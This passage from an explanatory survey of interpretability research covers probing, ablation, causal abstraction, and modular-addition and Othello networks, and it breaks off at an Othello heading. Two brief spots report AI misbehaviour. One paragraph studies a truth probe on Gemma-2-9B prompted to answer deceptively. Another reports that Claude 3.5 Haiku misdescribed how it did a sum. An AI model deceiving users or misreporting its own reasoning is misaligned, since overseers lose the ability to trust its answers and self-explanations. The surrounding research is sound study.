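All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large probe does almost as well on meaningless labels. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the large probe did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes read parts of speech a little more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The reason may be that individual words are easier to identify from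 the first layer.

Even a highly selective probe may be reading word identity rather than grammar, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the probe by predicting a network's activations from known features. They then remove the grammatical features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. In BERT, the grammatical features improved the prediction beyond what word identity provided. But like ordinary probing, this method only observes the activations, so it cannot show what the network does with them.

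*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks represent grammatical features that are useless for their task. The networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which were 69,652 of the 392,702 pairs in a standard set. Representing tense could not help them, because it never varied. Yet probes recovered tense from their activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This was within about two percentage points of the accuracy for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The results were similar for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

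The automatic rule for tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense pairs probably slipped through the sorting. But most of the tense information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, regardless of what the training task required. These embeddings are lists of numbers for individual words, produced by an earlier training run on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random embeddings instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 84% to 60%.

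### Removing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's final activations. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. If BERT uses the property, removing these directions should hurt its predictions more than removing the same number of random directions.

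Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because it could see the word it had to predict. The table gives results for five of the six properties in the study.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
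| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase boundaries did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a property can be readable without being used.

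Elazar and colleagues removed the information about phrase ends just before BERT's word-prediction layer, so their result shows only that BERT doesn't use it after that point. BERT may use it earlier, as they suggest. The result is also weaker when the word to be predicted is masked. Accuracy then starts at 57.7%, and removing the phrase-end information lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

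The figure for grammatical relations has a different problem. Removing them lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but removing random directions lowered it to 12%. The procedure had removed 738 directions, some of them overlapping, from activations with only 768 dimensions, so it left BERT with little information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that each remove only one direction per class, 41 in all. Mean projection removes the difference between the average activation of each class and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the class.

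With LEACE, word prediction fell from 94.1% to 86.8%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 93.7%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but the loss is about 7 percentage points, not 87. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal, which under the test's rules would have meant no evidence of use. The size of the effect still depends on the removal method, since mean projection lowered word prediction to 79.5%, even though probes afterwards found exactly as much about grammatical relations as they did after LEACE.

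The method used to remove a property also affects which layers appear to use it. *LEACE* (2023) compared the methods on parts of speech in BERT, layer by layer. The older method removed 360 dimensions from the activations and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

### Brackets

In ordinary sentences, word order, meaning and grammar often point to the same answer, so it is hard to say in advance which of them a network should use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on strings of nested brackets. Each opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same kind, and the most recently opened one must close first. Three properties describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets still open.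 The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in a tree. The tree has a branching point for each matched pair, with the two brackets and whatever they enclose beneath it. The values for the string ([{}]), read from left to right, are as follows.

| Bracket | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after this bracket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
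| Top of the stack after this bracket | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | none |
| Distance from the first bracket | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A network needs only the top of the stack to choose a closing bracket. After `([{}`, the top is `[`, so the only closing bracket that can come next is `]`.

The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The basic version learned strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Sharma and colleagues measured long-distance accuracy, the share of correct closing brackets among those at least 10 positions from their opening brackets. The basic networks scored between 98.2% and 100%.

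Probes could decode all three quantities to some degree, though distance only weakly. The probe for the top of the stack was right every time. The depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. For distance the correlation was only 0.35, and the probe's mean squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the mean.

The interventions showed much larger differences between these quantities. Ablating the depth directions had no effect on long-distance accuracy in four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 kinds of bracket and nesting up to 18 deep. Ablating the two main distance directions also had no effect, whereas ablating two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a closing bracket is due, the second layer's attention head puts about 98% of its weight on the bracket that has to be matched. Masking that one link lowered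 accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

Activation patching identified the same step. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network chose the wrong partner for it, then copied in activations from the unchanged string at the position of the closing bracket. This corrected every answer when the copies were made after the second layer's attention, but none when they were made before it. Only the failure of the earlier copies is informative. The later copies were bound to succeed, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because everything the network computes from there on depends only on the restored activations.

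The probe directions that seemed unused appear to help the network compute its attention to the matching bracket, on which the rest of the computation depends. This complicates the study's earlier results, which seem to show that the network uses the top of the stack and ignores depth and distance. An attention head sets how much weight one token gives another by comparing a list of numbers computed from the first token, called a query, with a list computed from the second, called a key. In an appendix experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys. Attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32.

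That experiment reports no comparison with random directions. Elsewhere in the same study, ablating eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.485, so almost any removal of that size harms these networks. The results show that the network needs the link to the matching bracket, but not whether it needs depth or distance to form that link.

### What an ablation without effect leaves open

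An ablation can underestimate how much a network relies on a piece of information if that information also travels by another route. Sharma and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to match a verb to its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between. In three of four training runs, masking the second layer's link between subject and verb reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run it did not, because part of the information had already travelled through the first layer. Masking the links in both layers did reduce accuracy to chance in that run.

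Another possibility is that the ablation removed the wrong direction. A small example shows how completely this can mislead. Let s be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let e be some unrelated quantity that is either 0.25 or −0.25. A network has two units:

a₁ = s + e and a₂ = e.

The network chooses a plural verb when a₁ + a₂ is positive. This sum equals s + 2e, which always has the same sign as s, so the network is always right. The best probe for number is a₁ − a₂, which equals s exactly. Ablating the probe's direction replaces both units with their average. This leaves the sum unchanged, so every answer stays the same even though the network's choice depends entirely on number.

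Mean projection would have detected this. The average activation is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular subjects, so mean projection would remove a₁. Only e would remain, and the network would do no better than chance.

The problem also occurs in real language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Only 22 of the 200 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that were only in the probe's group flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

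In the bracket networks, too, a probe reads the top of the stack from the residual stream without error, yet ablating the direction it found had far less effect than masking the attention link. The output layer receives only the residual stream, so the identity of the bracket to be closed must be there in a form that the network uses and the ablation did not remove.

Removing information from a model can also fail to reveal that the model uses it, if the removal happens too late. Sharma and colleagues took their probe directions from the output of the final layer, which comes after the attention head has found the matching bracket. If depth had helped the head find the bracket, removing depth from that output would not have affected the search.

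A null result also depends on what the researchers measure. Depth limits which brackets can come next in these strings, because none may open at the maximum depth and none may close at depth 0. A score for choosing the right closing bracket would not detect whether the model had stopped following either rule. The depth result is therefore evidence only about one measure, at one place in the network, for the directions that one probe found. It would support a broader claim if the researchers had removed all linearly decodable information about depth at each layer, compared this with random removals, and still found no change in any prediction.

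### Used, though a probe finds little

Vision transformers that count objects show the opposite mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* used images with black squares and rectangles that exactly filled the network's input patches. The network learned to count from 1 to 10 without error. In one experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A. The researchers copied the middle-layer activations at A's position in the two-object image to A's position in the one-object image. Object A was already there, but the network's answer changed from 1 to 2.

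The activations at A's position must therefore carry something about the rest of the image. Patching can produce false positives, as it does in the addition networks in the next section, but here the answer moved towards the image that supplied the activations, and the pattern recurred over 20 pairs of images. Further patching suggests that probes did poorly on these tokens because the information is imprecise. When the source image had three objects and the target image had one, copying the shared object's activations raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The small dataset may also have lowered the probe scores, since 1,000 images leave only 750 for training a probe on 768-dimensional activations, but the same amount of data was enough for over 90% accuracy in the final layers.

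The network also has an extra token, called CLS, from which it makes its final prediction. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. A plausible explanation is that later layers keep adding information from the objects to the CLS token, which would overwrite whatever the researchers had put there. The paper gives a similar explanation but calls it preliminary. If it is right, the count in the middle layers is an early version of the answer, and the failed replacement shows only that later layers were still updating it.

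### Readable early in training, used later

Two 2026 preprints track how the gap between the grammatical information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses changes during training. Both study Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout each model's 143,000 training steps.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. The tasks contrasted answer formats and did not test grammar. By step 1,000 in every model, a linear probe given one random example of each value of the target variable ranked the two correctly at least 99% of the time. The models' own answer scores took much longer to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the largest model, the same measure was 52% early in training, near chance, and reached 91% only at the final snapshot.

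Xun then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations, and compared the effect on the answer score with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was within two standard deviations of what random directions produced. It was significantly negative in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and positive in one. About two of 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so the exceptions are hard to interpret. Xun argues, however, that four negative results so close together are unlikely to be noise.

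The 43 null results are weak evidence that the models did not use the information. By the end of training, the largest model's answers separated right from wrong fairly well, so its activations must have contained information about the answer that it was using. The null results show only that intervening on one direction failed to change the answer. The two-unit network above would give the same result. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum unchanged, so the verb stays the same. Adding the difference between the plural and singular averages, (2, 0), turns every singular verb into a plural one.

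The pushes may also have been too weak to show an effect. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 over training, so a push of length 1 along that direction is about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. No such push changed the answer score by more than 0.016 in any model, while random pushes typically changed it by about 0.03 in the two largest models. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But if pushes in any direction barely affect the output, the experiment has little power to distinguish a used direction from an unused one. Repeating the experiment with two OLMo-2 models, from another family, gave a similar result, but it counted only as weak support under the rules Xun had fixed in advance.

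*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar directly, at the last step of a language model. This step multiplies the final activations by a table of weights, the readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the activations match the row for "are" better. Redundancy is less of a concern here because no later layer can recover what the readout misses.

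In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a probe on the final activations could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of activations, also stayed near chance, so the information came from the model's computation. Because the probe and the model's readout use the same activations, this is better evidence that the model wasn't using the information than a failed steering attempt would be. It is not conclusive, because a model that always gave "is" the higher probability, but by a smaller margin after a plural subject, would score exactly 50% while making some use of number.

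He and colleagues also kept the activations fixed and swapped in readouts from other points in training. At step 512, none of the intermediate readouts did better than chance on the verbs, so both the activations and the readout had to change before the model's output could reflect the information the probe had detected. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy on the verbs from 80% to 92.5%. This gain is fragile, since accuracy fell to 57% when the researchers rotated the final readout to align as closely as possible with the current one.

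To test whether the readout's pace of learning matters, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed in how large a correction the readout received at each step. These models had a simpler task, predicting how common the next word is. Their outputs caught up with the probe by step 1,024 with ordinary or larger corrections, and by step 2,048 with corrections a quarter of the usual size. The final prediction errors were almost the same. They ran each condition only once, at a scale where the readout makes up 42% of the model's weights, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. In the larger Pythia models, the outputs also caught up with the probes later on several tasks, so information that was unused at step 512 did not necessarily remain unused.

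## Addition networks and the test of a proposed algorithm

The grammar experiments tested whether a model uses one property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Arithmetic allows a more demanding test because researchers can write down a complete procedure for getting the answer and check whether a network follows each step.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

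The network treats numbers as angles, much as a clock does with modulus 12 and 30° for each hour. To add 8 and 6 on a clock, we add 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). It combines them with two standard identities:

cos(240° + 180°) = cos 240° × cos 180° − sin 240° × sin 180° = 0.5

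sin(240° + 180°) = sin 240° × cos 180° + cos 240° × sin 180° = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30° × c). This equals 0.5 × cos(30° × c) + 0.87 × sin(30° × c), which is a weighted sum of the two values above. The score peaks at 1 when c is 2.

But the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and with modulus 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Suppose a second clock turns 150° for each hour. The right answer, 2, still scores 1 on this clock, but the answers 1 and 3 now lie far from it.

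| Steps from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 30° clock | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score on the 150° clock | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With both clocks, the margin between the right answer and the next best is 1 instead of 0.13. The trained network used five circles. The step from one number to the next is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the circle.

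### Testing the account by ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed this procedure as periodic patterns in the weights and activations. Those patterns alone would be no stronger evidence than a good probe result, but the procedure can also be tested by removing parts of the network. If the network uses it, only ten directions in the MLP layer should matter, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The researchers measured how removing parts of the network affected the loss, a score for prediction error that is lower when the network gives the right answer more probability.

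Before any changes, the loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they kept only the ten directions, it fell by half. When they removed only those directions, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also tested the frequencies in the output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.

They then replaced parts of the network with the formula. In 433 of the 512 MLP units, an expression in sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation. Replacing the units' activations with these expressions raised the loss by 3% and changed none of the answers. This is stronger evidence than the ablations in the previous section, because it tests what the units compute as well as whether the network depends on them. Other moduli and depths gave broadly similar results.

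The same analysis shows that the network was developing a general procedure before tests on new sums would have revealed it. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies for the pairs it had trained on, but its loss on new pairs hardly moved. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

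### What carries over to multiplication

The network's success on new pairs is a narrow kind of transfer, because every number in those pairs appeared in training and the network learned a position for each. Its circles work only for modulus 113, and the modulus is not one of its inputs.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tested whether training on one operation helps with another. A transformer that had learned modular multiplication learned addition faster, and one that had learned addition could then learn multiplication. But when the researchers reused only the embeddings, which represent each input number as points on circles, the new network failed to generalise in either direction. Fixed random embeddings worked better than embeddings learned for the other operation.

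*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks use exponents to turn multiplication into addition, which would explain this. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. A network can do this by adding angles as before, if it places the numbers around the circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The machinery for adding angles would then be useful for both operations, but the positions learned for one would be wrong for the other.

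Earlier work concluded that networks use every frequency at once to multiply, and so must multiply differently from the way they add. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, that impression came from analysing the network with the numbers in their usual order.

### Clocks and pizzas

Attention heads make it easier for a network to multiply the cosines and sines of a by those of b, since a head can multiply one quantity by another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights so that they no longer depended on the input. The network still learned to add perfectly, this time modulo 59, but by a different procedure, which they call the Pizza. They call the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock.

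The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock again. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 8 and 2, is the centre of the circle, which has no direction.

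This weakness distinguishes the two procedures. For a circle with angle w per number, the scores for answer c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The score for the right answer depended on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but not in a standard transformer. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

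The Pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Its embeddings also contained three more circles, which a probe would find even though they had little effect on the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these formed early in training to handle opposite numbers and then lost most of their influence.

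Networks were more likely to learn the Clock with stronger attention and the Pizza with greater width, but many learned neither. Among transformers that got every held-out sum right, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four layers had circular embeddings. The study does not explain most of the non-circular networks. Perfect accuracy on held-out sums is therefore poor evidence that a network uses any particular algorithm, and circular embeddings are compatible with at least two.

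Researchers dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share a more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that both turn a pair of positions on circles into one position on a circle, but through different intermediate steps. The disagreement is partly about how much detail belongs in an algorithm, so any test has to specify which intermediate steps a network must share with the proposed algorithm.

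### Swapping an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction is a way to state that requirement. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and check that interventions on both have the same effect. Take a network that adds three numbers, and the proposal that it adds the first two before the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

An interchange intervention is activation patching applied to the causal model as well as the network. Researchers copy one variable's value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the causal model takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, and outputs 12. If a unit in the network plays the role of S, copying its activation from the source run into the base run must change the network's answer from 6 to 12.

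Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of base and source, in which the network gives the same output as the causal model. It can be very low even when the network never makes a mistake. In the network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, if the idle unit is matched to a + b, swapping its value never changes the answer. If every input is a random digit from 0 to 9, the network's output then matches the causal model's only when a + b is the same in both runs, which is 6.7% of the time.

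### Searching for the right direction

No single unit need hold S, even in a network that follows the algorithm. Suppose two units each hold a mixture:

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

output = 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

The network correctly outputs S + c, but swapping either unit alone gives the wrong result. The combination 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals S, and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals c. Researchers can therefore convert the activations to these two coordinates, swap only the first, and convert back.

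| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 3.6 | 10.2 | 15 |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 0.6 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Base with 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ from the source | 5.4 | 7.8 | 12 |

In a real network, nobody knows the right combination in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activations and makes swaps in the rotated coordinates. It then adjusts the rotation in small steps, without changing the network's weights, until the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible. The original version requires researchers to choose how many dimensions a variable occupies. *Interpretability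 at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, extended the method to learn that number too.

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that takes four objects as input and is trained to report whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer, the search reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of whole units. In the third layer, it did no better than chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples the search used.

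The second experiment shows why even a perfect score needs further checking. A version of BERT had learned to judge whether changing one word in a sentence, such as "taxi" to "car", preserves its truth. The search found a part of the activations that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second". But a further search could split that part almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network was storing the two words at that point and could have worked out the relation later. The variables for equal pairs did not split this way.

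The same thing can happen with sums. If a network has separate units for a, b and c and adds them all in its last step, copying the units for a and b together changes the answer from 6 to 12, just as if the network had stored S. The results of copying the units for b and c together fit equally well with an algorithm that adds b and c first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) emphasises that more than one algorithm can align with the same network. Here, copying the unit for a alone would change the answer to 9, which would show that the network doesn't keep only the sum of a and b.

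### A patch that works through an idle route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for a swap to succeed even though the network never uses the variable. We can reproduce it by adding a unit to the network with the idle sum:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = 0

h₃ = a + b + c

output = 2h₂ + h₃

On every real input, h₂ is 0 and the answer comes from h₃ alone, because the output ignores h₁. Suppose the search finds the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 3 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the source (4, 5, 6), so the swap has to add 6 to the sum, 3 to each unit. That makes h₂ equal to 3, and the output becomes 2 × 3 + 6 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs match in the same way for every pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100% even though the network does not follow the algorithm.

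The unit h₁ carries the information but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ affects the output but normally carries no information. The swap moves information from h₁ to h₂ along a path that is normally inactive. In this network, this is easy to check by copying h₁ and h₂ in full. That is a larger intervention than copying one direction within them, yet it leaves the answer at 6, because h₂ is 0 in both runs.

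Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find natural and want to keep. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They dispute how common and how serious the problem is, but directions still need to be checked, since the example above scores perfectly and is still wrong.

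### When the alignment does the work

A more general objection concerns the alignment map, the function that converts activations into the coordinates where researchers make their swaps. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every output can be reached from every layer.

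This is roughly because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can identify each input from its activations, compute what S should be, and after a swap set the activations to whatever values make the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network is doing.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. The maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data.

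Restricting the map to rotations helps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotations scored nearly perfectly only once training had finished, and their score roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence that the network encodes such variables linearly, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it.

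Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to expose the same problem in probes, and similar remedies apply here. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks and found that its accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but improved when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. An interchange accuracy of 100% means little without a baseline from untrained networks, a limit on the map, and a test on inputs not used to fit the map.

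### Intermediate steps that the answer bypasses

Some experiments patch a whole route between two positions instead of searching for a direction. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, counting positions from 0 on the right. Dividing N by Bᴰ, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing by B gives the digit. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255 ÷ 16 is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15.

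The networks answered 99.83% of questions correctly on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training. Linear probes at the position of D recovered Bᴰ and the quotient almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation that a probe accounts for) of 1.00 and 0.96. The probes also did well on untrained networks, so much of this information needed no learning, and the probe results do not establish that the network calculates the quotient there and passes it to the output.

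Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the position of D with what they would have read on another question. If the other question has N = 100 and the same B and D, for example, its rounded quotient is 6, so the answer should move from 15 towards 6 if this route carries the quotient. When the other question differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the answer switched to the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The patch therefore worked, and the route carried the position of the requested digit but nothing about N or B that affected the answer.

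A wider search for the connections that matter suggested that the network carries N, B and D to the output mostly separately and combines them late. Darade and Thorat did not work out how it combines them, so the network may still calculate something like the quotient at the output. Their result rules out one version of the algorithm, in which the network takes the quotient from the position where probes find it. The tests used the same ranges as training, with numbers below 1,000 and bases between 2 and 30, so they don't show whether the results transfer beyond those ranges.

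### Ordinary addition in language models

The networks so far learned only arithmetic. A language model learns it from text, along with everything else, and adds ordinary numbers without a modulus. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined several language models, including versions of Llama 3, and found no single procedure. A small set of MLP units did most of the computation, and each unit responded to a simple numerical pattern and raised the probability of answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, one unit might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another answers that end in 2, and only 82 fits both. The Othello-playing network in the next section may work out its board in a similarly piecemeal way.

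This is a bag of heuristics. It can handle sums the model has never seen if they fall in the ranges its heuristics cover, but there is no reason to expect it to work for much larger numbers. A procedure for carrying digits would extend to those numbers, as long as the network could keep repeating it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different account of similar models. It reports that they place numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles, and add them much as the Clock does. The two accounts may be compatible, because a unit that favours answers ending in 2 responds periodically to the sum and so could be both one of Nikankin's heuristics and part of a rough Clock. However, they lead to different expectations about new numbers, since a rule for turning a helix extends beyond the examples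 more readily than a list of ranges.

Anthropic's 2025 report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another found its last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, which differs from what the researchers found inside the model.

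The same feature was also active in different text, such as a citation in which the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The year is the volume number plus a fixed starting year, although the citation contains no explicit addition. This is broader transfer than in the modular addition network, because the model uses one component in tasks that look unrelated. However, only a single fact about last digits carries over, and its reuse doesn't show that the model has a general method of addition.

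## The board state inside an Othello-playing network

A network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello needs much more information than the addition networks, which had to compute a single number. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, and those colours keep changing. Researchers can calculate the true board state after every move, so they can check square by square whether a network represents it.

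### Predicting moves without a board

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs in several directions, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

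Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next Othello move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The researchers gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no indication of which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. Most later work uses the first version, known as Othello-GPT.

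In new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5. C5 is one of Black's four possible opening moves, so this withheld a quarter of all possible games. The new network's error rate on those games was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been looking up sequences it had seen. But players fill C5 later in the other games, and different sequences can lead to the same board, so the test doesn't show whether the network tracks the board or applies a large collection of local rules.

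### Reading the board and editing it

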